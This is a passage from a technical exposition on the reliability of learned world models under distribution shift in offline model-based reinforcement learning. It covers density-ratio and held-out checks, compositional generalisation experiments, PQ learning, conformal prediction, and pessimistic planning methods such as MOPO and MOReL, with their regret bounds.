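Nam and colleagues explain how much can go wrong in such gaps. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, with next state $T(s,a)$, and an expert who always takes action $\pi_E(s)$ in state $s$ produced all the training data. The model

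$$\hat T(s,a)=T(s,\pi_E(s))$$

ignores the action it receives and predicts what follows the expert's action instead. It has zero error on the expert's data, and no amount of that data would reveal the fault.

A joint check estimates the density of the whole state-action vector to look for such gaps. It then calculates the fraction of new vectors that have a higher density than the lowest 1% of training vectors. For AnyGoal, the state-action vector has 4 numbers in the simplest task and 33 in the most complex.

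Density estimates become unreliable with so many dimensions. AnyGoal sets its threshold from the estimated densities at the training points, and each of these points has its own bump centred on it. This hardly matters in 4 dimensions. But with 100,000 training points in 33 dimensions, independent and normally distributed coordinates, and the bump width that the benchmark's rule prescribes, a point's own bump outweighs all the others together by a factor of more than a million on average. Fresh data from the training policy has no such bumps, so it would almost always fall below the threshold. Real robot states vary in far fewer directions, which reduces the problem, but a low joint score is hard to interpret without the score of a held-out training run.

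Even a perfect density estimate would show only where data are scarce. The model might still predict well there, or predict badly where data are plentiful.

Another check needs no data from the new policy. Nam and colleagues kept a recorded state fixed, replaced the recorded action with nine alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the expert's behaviour was most constrained, such as where the agent approached the block in a pushing task. They caution that low sensitivity to the action doesn't prove a prediction wrong. For example, a cart pressed against a wall should stay put whatever forward speed it receives. Like other runtime signals of hallucination, low sensitivity can indicate a problem but not its size.

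### Estimating the density ratio

The harm from a gap in the data depends on how often the new policy visits it, which the density ratio takes into account. A common way to estimate the ratio is to mix equal numbers of state-action pairs from the log and from the new policy, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a pair came from the new policy, the estimated ratio is $p/(1-p)$. On the ramp, where new pairs outnumber logged ones by a thousand to one, $p$ should be about 0.999.

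The logged data limit how precisely the ratio can be estimated. If a log of 10,000 independent transitions contains exactly one from the ramp, the ramp's true share of the training distribution could still be as low as one in a million at 99% confidence, which would make the ratio 100,000 instead of 1,000. If the log contains none, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. The engineer already suspects the ramp, but the coverage coefficient is the maximum ratio over all regions, and a small region that nobody has thought of could have a larger one.

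A simple classifier can also fail to detect a shift that is visible in the data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dense cluster of test points that is close to the training data and that no straight boundary can separate from it. The classifier's estimated ratio would be far too low in that cluster.

### Running the new policy

The most convincing check is to run the new policy in the real environment and compare the model's predictions with what happens. The test data then come from $d^\pi$, so no ratio is needed.

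To certify that a fixed model's error is below $\varepsilon$, the engineer can reuse the earlier limit of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ on the chance that a worse model gets $n$ independent transitions right. For 99% confidence this limit has to be at most 0.01, so the test needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{4.6}{\varepsilon}$$

transitions without a mistake. Certifying an error below 0.001 takes about 4,600 of them. To get the same figure from logged data at a coverage coefficient of 1,000, the engineer has to certify a logged error below one in a million, which takes about 4.6 million transitions without a mistake. Both samples contain about 460 ramp steps on average.

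Large faults show up much sooner. The model that treats the ramp as level floor has a 99% chance of making a mistake within 44 transitions from the new policy. With logged data, it takes about 46,000 transitions to reach the same chance.

The test is strict enough that a model with a true error of 0.0005, half the permitted level, passes only 10% of the time. A test that allows one mistake needs about 6,600 transitions for the same guarantee, and one that allows two needs about 8,400. The engineer must fix the model and decide how many mistakes to allow before seeing the results. If the engineer tests ten models on the same data and keeps one that makes no mistakes, the same guarantee requires about 6,900 transitions. Changing the policy after the test changes the occupancy distribution, so the certificate no longer applies.

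Steps within an episode are not independent. An engineer can get around this by using one randomly chosen step from each episode, but that takes 4,600 episodes. An engineer who mainly wants to predict deliveries can test whole episodes instead. If the model makes no mistake in 90 complete episodes, then with 99% confidence it makes a mistake in fewer than 5% of episodes. In a deterministic warehouse, real and imagined runs differ only after a mistake. Since each episode has at most one delivery, the predicted average number of deliveries per episode is off by at most 0.05. A one-step error of 0.001 over 50 steps gives the same limit. The 90 episodes contain 4,500 steps, so the dependence between steps does not increase the number of steps needed for this purpose.

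When the dynamics are random, one observed next state can't show whether the predicted probabilities are right. The engineer can still compare the predicted return with the average return in real runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the average number of deliveries to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 episodes.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues measured how models perform when each factor passes its checks individually but the combinations of factors are new. They trained models on four standard tasks: moving a dot between two rooms through a gap (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), inserting a peg (Insert-Peg), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). They then tested the models on eight variants with the same dynamics but different goals, using 400 recorded episodes per variant. All factors passed, though some only narrowly.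 In the TwoRoom variant, 95.7% of actions met the density threshold, just above the 95% needed to pass.

In four variants, the agent moves mostly in free space. It follows a bent route (TR-Route), keeps away from the block (Avoid-T), moves around the peg's target box (Avoid-Peg), or moves the arm without intending to move the cube (Cube-Hop). In the other four, which depend on contact, the agent places the block across the goal shape (Stack-T), pushes it away from its goal (Push-T Antigoal), pulls the peg out (Extract-Peg), or grips the cube by opposite edges (Cube-Diagonal).

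Five of the models learned from images. LeWorldModel, the Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict compressed representations, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate video. Three further predictors received the true physical state, so poor vision couldn't explain their errors. Nam and colleagues measured each model's squared prediction error on recorded actions and also used each model for planning. In each round, the planner improved a batch of 300 candidate action sequences 30 times, then carried out the result for 25 steps.

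Each of the three predictors was given true states and tested on four contact-rich variants. In ten of the twelve cases, the error over five environment steps was between 13 and about 1,000 times the error on the original task. The table gives the results for one predictor, a transformer called AdaLN after the way it takes in actions. Its errors on the variants were calculated by multiplying the reported ratios by the reported errors on the original tasks.

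| Variant | Error on original task | Error on variant | Ratio | Planning success, original to variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-T | 0.000005 | 0.0024 | 476 | 92.7% to 70.7% |
| Push-T Antigoal | 0.000005 | 0.00026 | 52 | 92.7% to 81.3% |
| Extract-Peg | 0.0035 | 0.19 | 54 | 74.0% to 16.7% |
| Cube-Diagonal | 0.000056 | 0.053 | 940 | 30.0% to 18.7% |
| TR-Route | 0.0000047 | 0.0000002 | 0.05 | 100% to 100% |
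| Avoid-T | 0.000005 | 0.000006 | 1.2 | 92.7% to 100% |
| Avoid-Peg | 0.0035 | 0.0051 | 1.5 | 74.0% to 92.0% |
| Cube-Hop | 0.000056 | 0.00078 | 14 | 30.0% to 95.3% |

The largest ratios come from tiny errors on the original tasks. Push-T Antigoal and Extract-Peg have almost the same ratio, yet planning lost 12% of its successes on the first and 77% on the second, so the ratio alone is clearly a poor predictor of the share of successes lost. Across the four contact-rich variants, that share increases with the absolute error, but four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the errors come from different state spaces.

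A low ratio can also be misleading. The third state-based predictor, a small version of DriftWorld, had a lower error on Cube-Diagonal than on the original cube task. But its error on the original task was already 0.052, about the same as the AdaLN predictor's error after it rose 940-fold.

The results were milder in free space, where most errors with true states stayed close to their original level or fell. The exception was Cube-Hop, where errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold for two of the predictors, although planning succeeded more often with both. The improvement in planning may come partly from an easier task, because success in the cube tasks requires the cube to end near its target position, and in Cube-Hop an untouched cube is already there.

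Planning success can fall even when prediction accuracy improves. In TwoRoom, all five image-based models predicted more accurately over 25 steps on the new route than on the original task, but planning success fell for three of them.

| Model | Error on TR-Route relative to TwoRoom | Planning success, TwoRoom to TR-Route |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.94 | 89.3% to 80.7% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 0.19 | 100% to 100% |
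| DINO-WM | 0.76 | 100% to 100% |
| DriftWorld | 0.01 | 90.0% to 73.3% |
| IRASim | 0.82 | 76.0% to 62.0% |

All the positions in the new route were familiar, so the images were too. The three state-based predictors planned almost perfectly on both tasks. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned representations distort the distances or action effects that the planner relies on. Prediction error and planning success are also measured on different data. The error is averaged over recorded routes, whereas each planning round tries about 9,000 action sequences, most of them unrecorded. The contrast is even sharper for DriftWorld on Avoid-T, where its five-step error fell by 29% while its planning success fell from 43% to zero.

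If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, a model may be able to combine what it learned about each part separately, so these results don't mean that every new combination needs its own data.

### When the policy reacts to the model's predictions

AnyGoal's prediction test replays recorded actions. But when researchers use a world model to evaluate a policy, they run the two in a closed loop, where the policy chooses each action based on the model's latest prediction. An error in one predicted image can therefore change the next action.

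In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of generated videos with closed-loop agreement in robot manipulation. They sampled 324,000 short video segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition, and chained them into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. Three people scored each episode from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 meant that the generated episode had the same outcome, success or failure, as the real one, and a score of 0 or 1 meant that it did not. Within each pair of scores, the higher one went to the more realistic video.

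Some automatic video measures correlated strongly with these human scores across the competition entries, at 0.88 for keeping objects stable between frames and 0.86 for plausible perspective. Others correlated negatively. The correlation for background stability was −0.45, because a model that ignores every action and generates a still picture has a perfectly stable background. The strong positive correlations arise partly because the human score itself rewards realistic video.

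Ma and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to do the scoring. Its score matched the human score exactly for 87.8% of videos and was within one point for 99.2%. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a one-point error can confuse a wrong outcome, scored 1, with a right one, scored 2.

They then ran policies inside the models on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes, and compared the success rates with those of real robots. The competition models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the policy had acted badly. The success rates from GigaWorld-1, the team's own model, were closer to the real ones, but the team ran this evaluation itself, on only four tasks. Its headline improvement of 14.9% over a strong general-purpose video model is in the average of six video measures, so it doesn't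 show how much closed-loop agreement with real robots improved. An engineer who wants to rank policies inside a model should check the ranking against real runs of at least some of those policies.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Unlabelled data from the new policy can also support formal guarantees. The missing labels are more likely to be rewards or safety costs than next states, because a recorded run already includes the next states. For example, a log may show every movement of the cart, but somebody has to open the boxes to find out whether the contents broke.

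Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PQ learning* for this setting, where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution. The learner receives labelled inputs from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It returns a model $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which the model may predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\text{ is wrong and }x\in S]\le\varepsilon .$$

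The guarantee holds for any $P$ and $Q$, provided that the correct labels don't change and the model class contains the true labelling function. By contrast, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists earlier work that assumes a bounded density ratio. The limit on abstention under $P$ is essential because, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out, a model that always abstained would otherwise meet the guarantee.

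The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ as usual. It then searches the class for another model that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but often disagrees on the new ones, and rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such models. Suppose the log contains no ramp data and $h$ predicts the ramp as if it were level floor. The true model agrees with $h$ on the whole log but disagrees on the ramp. Rejectron can therefore find the true model and reject the ramp, although it can't determine which of the two models is right.

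The learner's abstention rate under the new policy is at most its rate under $P$ plus the total variation distance, or about 10% of steps for the cart. Those steps occur in every episode, so the learner could not predict any complete run. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to sequences by certifying whole trajectories of imitation policies.

PQ learning also needs more data. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples and a VC dimension of $d$, the best achievable $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with $d/n$ when the two distributions are the same. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, PQ learning needs about 10 million examples of each kind instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best model in the class has an error of up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, which is about 0.01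 when $\eta=0.0001$.

Abstention is stricter than penalising uncertain predictions, because a planner can still use a penalised prediction if its predicted reward is high enough. Rejectron was the main motivation for *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which uses a learned test to decide whether a shift is harmful.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

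*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) replaces abstention on single inputs with one decision about the whole test set. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and either rejects or returns a model. Any model it returns must, with high probability, have test error at most $\varepsilon$. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner must return a model with high probability.

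These conditions allow a test to reject any change, however harmless, so a rejection doesn't show that the model is wrong under the new policy. Klivans and colleagues prove that any PQ learner yields such a test. One natural way to build it is to run the PQ learner and reject if it abstains on too many test inputs.

The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input coordinates. It rejects if any low-order moment of the test data is too far from the training value, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that agree closely on the training distribution also agree closely on the test distribution. The method requires the true labelling rule to lie between two polynomials that are close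 to each other on average.

The number of moments grows quickly with their order. A vector of 33 numbers, as in AnyGoal's peg task, has about 66,000 moments of order up to four and about 1.9 billion of order up to ten. For classes such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that every such test takes time exponential in the number of dimensions $d$, whereas ordinary learning takes time exponential in only about $\sqrt d$. Their efficient methods also assume a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian, which warehouse logs are unlikely to follow.

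No such test can avoid an error on the order of the joint error $\lambda$, and unlabelled data cannot reveal how large $\lambda$ is.

### Prediction regions under a shift

*Conformal prediction* attaches a region to each prediction, for example a disc around the cart's predicted position. The engineer measures the model's error on $n$ calibration transitions not used in training. If a new transition comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors. A disc whose radius is the 990th smallest of 999 calibration errors therefore contains the true position with probability at least 99%.

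That probability is an average over the logged distribution. The faulty cart model makes errors only on the ramp, so its 99% radius on logged data is almost certainly zero. Under the new policy, the true position then lies outside the disc on every ramp step, or 10% of the time.

*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for covariate shift with the density ratio $w$. Given all $n+1$ state-action pairs but not which one is new, the chance that a particular pair is the new one is proportional to its ratio. With calibration errors $e_i$, the radius is the smallest $r$ for which

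$$\sum_{i:\,e_i\le r}w(s_i,a_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)+w(s,a)\Big),$$

where $(s,a)$ is the new pair and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of missing. If no radius satisfies this, the region is the whole space.

Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and the engineer has 10,000 logged calibration transitions, one of them on the ramp. A new ramp step has a weight of 1,000, about 9% of the total. This exceeds the permitted 1%, so the region is infinite. For a new step on level floor, the one logged ramp transition carries about 10% of the weight, so the disc must be large enough to cover the model's error on the ramp. Even if the engineer knows the ratios, the method needs about 99,000 calibration transitions to give a finite disc on the ramp, compared with 99 when there is no shift.

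The problem is harder when the engineer derives the policy from the trained model, because the new state-action pair then depends on the training data and a fixed ratio no longer describes the shift. The method for this *feedback covariate shift* treats each of the $n+1$ pairs in turn as the new one. It retrains the model on the other $n$ transitions, derives the policy again, and computes the probability that this policy would have reached the pair. It then divides that probability by the pair's probability under the logged distribution and uses the result in place of the weight.

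The true outcome of the new pair is unknown, so the method has to repeat the calculation for every outcome it considers. With 1,000 transitions and 100 possible outcomes, this takes about 100,000 rounds of training unless the model has a shortcut for leaving out one transition. The calculation is most practical when a model picks a single action with known probabilities. Over 50 steps of driving, the chance of reaching a given pair also depends on the unknown dynamics, so the engineer can't compute the weights exactly.

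## When the policy is chosen by optimising against the model

The bounds for transferring a model's error to another distribution assume that the target policy is fixed before data collection. A planner breaks this assumption because it chooses the policy with the highest predicted return. Its choice therefore depends on the model's errors and favours policies whose returns the model overestimates.

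### Choosing the largest of many noisy predictions

Suppose a planner must choose one of 101 routes. Drivers have tested the first route many times, and the model correctly predicts that it saves 2 minutes. Nobody has tried the other 100, and none of them saves any time. The model's predictions for these are noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 minute.

An untested route picked in advance has only a 2.3% chance of a predicted saving above 2 minutes, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 has one. When that happens, the planner picks the route with the largest predicted saving and saves nothing. Although each prediction is right on average, the largest of the 100 is too high, averaging 2.5 minutes. With 10,000 untested routes, the largest would average about 3.9 minutes, and the planner would almost never use the tested route.

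Searching harder therefore doesn't help once model error dominates. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) describe a robot planner that simulates candidate actions in a video model, and they split the loss from one planning step into parts. With $N$ candidates in a space of $d$ dimensions, the part due to coarse search shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. The world model's error is a separate term that $N$ doesn't reduce. If that term must cover the worst error among the candidates, as in the route example, it can grow with $N$.

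The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose carts stall on the ramp, but the model treats it as level floor. The shortcut then looks fast, so the planner sends every cart over it. If instead carts can cross the ramp but the model predicts they will stall, the planner avoids it and loses only the time the shortcut would have saved.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the logging policy hardly ever takes the action that leads to a region of negative rewards. The region is so rare in the data that the model can assign a reward of 20 to part of it with almost no effect on the training loss. The best policy in the model then goes straight to that part.

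In an earlier experiment, described in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) lowered a planner's real reward by changing only about 1% of a model's parameters. They took a trained model of a pole balancing on a moving base and searched for changes to its last layer that reduced the reward, with a large penalty if the model's likelihood on held-out data fell. The reward dropped from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such models exist but not that ordinary training produces them.

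### A bound on regret

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest predicted return, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy to compare it with, such as the best one. The *regret* is the real return that the planner gives up by choosing $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$. Adding and subtracting the two predicted returns gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

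The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted return. Hence

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\big|\hat J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)\big|+\big|\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big| .$$

If the planner gets within some tolerance of the highest predicted return, the bound grows by that tolerance. In the route example, the model predicts the tested route perfectly, so all the regret comes from overestimating the chosen route.

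The simulation lemma bounds the error in evaluating a policy in terms of the model's one-step error under that policy's own occupancy distribution, so the data must cover both the planner's chosen policy and the comparison policy. An engineer can name the comparison policy in advance, but the planner's choice is known only after training. Without restrictions on that choice, a guarantee made before training must bound the evaluation error of every policy the planner could choose.

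Covering every policy can take much more data than covering one. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 aisles and, for each aisle, some policy spends half its time there. However the engineer collects the data, at least one aisle makes up no more than a thousandth of it, so the coverage coefficient for that aisle's policy is at least 500. If the data only had to cover one particular policy, the coefficient could be 1. The size of the policy class doesn't loosen the guarantee any further, because the maximum-likelihood bound limits the model's error on the logged data, and that limit is the same for every policy.

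The same argument applies when the dynamics are known and the reward is learned. Suppose a learned reward function is right everywhere except on the ramp, where it gives 1 per step instead of 0. Its error on the logged data is only 0.0001. A policy that spends a whole 50-step episode on the ramp has a predicted return of 50 and a real return of 0. If the best policy has a real return of 49, the planner chooses the ramp instead, and its regret is 49.

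A low enough training error limits regret if the data include every state-action pair, but the error may have to be very small. With 10,000 equally common pairs, a policy that stays in one of them has a coverage coefficient of 10,000. Keeping the regret below 0.1 per step then requires an average reward error of at most 0.000005 on the training distribution.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

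One way to limit the damage is to keep the policy, or the imagined runs that train it, near the data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, analysed this approach and introduced the method MBPO (model-based policy optimization). Let $\varepsilon_m$ limit the model's average total variation error under the logging policy at every time step. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ limit the total variation distance between the new and old policies' action probabilities in any state. With rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, they prove that

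$$J(\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{4r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} .$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the bound subtracts $40{,}000\,\varepsilon_\pi$ from the predicted return even when the model is perfect on the logged data. For a 1% change in the policy, that is 400, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is so loose because it allows for the model being completely wrong wherever the new policy differs from the old one.

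Starting each imagined run from a recorded state and stopping after $k$ steps gives errors fewer steps to accumulate. In the corresponding bound, however, each extra step subtracts at most $\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ from the error term and adds $(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, leaving out a common factor of $2r_{\max}$. The bound is therefore always tightest at $k=0$, which means not using the model.

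Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes. They trained models on data from one policy, continued to optimise that policy, and tested the models on the intermediate policies without retraining them. Error grew as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data. More data therefore improved predictions under nearby policies as well as under the policy that collected the data.

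With a measured error $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi$, extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps tightens the bound as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi>\varepsilon'$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is tightest with rollouts of 69 steps if the measured error is half the policy divergence, and 11 steps if it is 90%. If the error is as large as the divergence, the best length is still zero.

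The measurement covers only the policies that these training runs reached, so it doesn't bound the error under a policy that a planner selects because the model is wrong about it. Short rollouts don't rule out such policies either, because a five-step rollout from the foot of the ramp can cross the whole ramp. MBPO has two further safeguards. It trains an *ensemble*, several networks fitted to the same task, and picks one at random for each prediction. It also keeps collecting real data, which can correct the model, but this isn't possible when learning from a fixed log.

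### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

In 2020, two groups independently adapted this kind of planning to fixed logs. Both used *pessimism*, which means choosing a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its return where data are scarce. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

The theory requires $u(s,a)$ to be at least the $L_1$ distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions at every state-action pair. With $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the version of the simulation lemma that follows imagined runs ensures that the penalised return $\tilde J(\pi)$ never exceeds the real one. Let $\hat\pi$ now be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let $U(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ along imagined runs of $\pi$. For every policy $\pi$,

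$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi)\ge J(\pi)-2\lambda\,U(\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\tilde J$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises it. The third applies the lemma again, to the comparison policy. The final bound does not include the error in evaluating the chosen policy, so the data no longer need to cover every policy that the planner might choose.

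At $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, $\lambda$ is 99 and the maximum return is 100. If $u$ is 0.001 at every step of the comparison policy's imagined runs, regret is guaranteed to be at most 19.8. For the model that treats the ramp as level floor, $u$ has to be 2 on the ramp, so the penalty for each ramp step is 198 before discounting. This exceeds the maximum return, so it effectively rules out using the ramp.

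Nobody knows the true error at every pair, so Yu and colleagues estimate it with an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and $u$ is the largest predicted spread. They acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave $\lambda$ for the user to tune.

If $u$ is too low somewhere, the penalised return is no longer a lower bound, and the planner favours places where this error makes a policy look good. This can happen when the data include no ramps, since every network may then confidently predict level floor. If $u$ is too high, the planner avoids places where the model is accurate. On a wet floor, for example, the predicted spread is large even when the model predicts the probabilities of sliding correctly. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*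 (2024), later researchers used other ensemble-based estimates in MOPO, but these were also heuristics.

In *Mismatched No More* (2022), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues tried to learn the correction with a classifier that distinguishes real next states from predicted ones. Their lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return holds for any model and any policy, but only if the classifier is optimal. During training, the classifier compares next states only after state-action pairs from the real data, so it gets no training examples from a ramp that nobody has crossed.

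When the model generalises well, a policy trained with a penalty can still improve greatly on the logged behaviour. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best logged episode had a return of 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017 with its penalty and 2,971 without it. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. The best logged return was 2,312, and MOPO reached 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

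### Stopping at unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. A detector marks a state-action pair as known only if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the policy receives the lowest possible reward for ever.

Suppose that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the starting distribution is known, and the planner finds the best policy in the modified model. The regret is then at most

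$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the time at which the comparison policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, returns lie between $-100$ and 100. With $\alpha=0.001$, the first term is about 40. The second is 121 if the comparison policy reaches unknown territory at step 50, but only 1.3 if it does so at step 500.

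In practice, the detector compares the predictions of four networks and marks a pair as unknown if any two differ by more than a tuned threshold. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. If they all treat the ramp as level floor, the detector marks it as known and the planner can route over it without restriction. If the threshold is too strict, almost everything outside the logged routes leads to HALT, and the planner can do little more than imitate the log.

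Pessimism helped in the experiments. Planning in an unmodified model at first worked about as well as some earlier model-free methods, but on three of the four simulated robots its real return could fall sharply after a few hundred policy updates. MOReL's real return improved steadily, and its predicted return never substantially exceeded it.

The table shows scores from a standard benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" data also include runs from a fully trained one, and "mixed" data come from all stages of training up to a set level of performance.

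| Data | Copying logged actions | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |

On Hopper's medium-expert data, copying the logged actions scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7, less than the same method without a penalty. Under MOPO's theorem, this can happen only if $u$ was large along the expert's runs, if $u$ was not a true upper bound, or if the planner failed to find the best policy in the penalised model. MOReL did much better on Hopper and Walker2d, but MOPO scored higher on all the HalfCheetah datasets. The two methods also differ in their planners and in how the researchers averaged the scores, so the comparison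 doesn't isolate the effect of MOReL's hard limit. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved performance guarantees for variants of both methods.

### When the best policy lies outside the data

Pessimism gives a weak guarantee if the best policy leaves the data early. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this loss is unavoidable for any method that learns only from the log. For $\gamma$ of at least 0.95, they construct an environment in which the best policy spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its discounted time at pairs missing from the data. Every policy learned from those data has a regret of at least

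$$\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}} .$$

The result holds for shares up to a limit, about 0.2% at $\gamma=0.99$. At that limit, the regret is at least 1.2, more than five times the maximum reward from the missing steps themselves. A wrong choice in those steps can also lose the policy later rewards.

If no logged cart crossed the ramp, no planner can tell from the log whether carts stall there. A pessimistic planner avoids the ramp and loses a useful shortcut if carts can cross it, while an optimistic planner uses the ramp and risks stranding its carts. Pessimism is attractive when stranding carts is worse than losing the shortcut.

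The learned policy's return therefore depends heavily on the quality of the logging policy. With datasets of equal size, MOReL's Hopper policy had a return of 3,642 when a partly trained policy collected the data and 2,354 when a random one did. For a four-legged robot, the returns were 3,663 and 1,001.

### Judging each policy by the worst plausible model

Both 2020 guarantees require a bound on the model's error at every state-action pair. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, note that such bounds are available only for special classes, such as certain linear models and Gaussian processes. Their method instead uses a set of plausible models. It fits a maximum-likelihood model, then keeps every model in the class $\mathcal P$ whose squared total variation distance from it, averaged over the recorded pairs, is below a threshold.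 If the class contains the true dynamics and the threshold is set correctly, this set also contains them with high probability.

The method gives each policy a score $J_{\text{low}}(\pi)$, which is its lowest return under any model in the set, and selects the policy with the highest score. Since the true dynamics are in the set, the score never exceeds the real return, and so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)-J_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)-J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*).$$

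Only the comparison policy's evaluation error remains. To bound it, Uehara and Sun define coverage relative to the model class:

$$C^\dagger_{\pi^*}=\sup_{P'\in\mathcal P}\frac{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\|P'(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\|P'(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\big]} .$$

The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of a model's squared error under the comparison policy to its squared error on the logged distribution. It never exceeds the ordinary coverage coefficient and can be much smaller. For physics models with one unknown constant, the coefficient is 1 if a wrong value causes the same error everywhere, even if the logged carts never crossed the ramp. If some candidate is wrong only on the ramp, the coefficient for the new cart policy is 1,000.

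For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger_{\pi^*}\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

leaving out a constant inside the logarithm. Ignoring constants, a limit of 10 with a million models, $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ takes about 18 million transitions when the coefficient is 1, and 18 billion when it is 1,000. The bound holds for all comparison policies at once, so the engineer doesn't have to name one. In the warehouse with 1,000 aisles, the method can compete with a policy that uses a well-recorded aisle, regardless of how little data the other 999 have.

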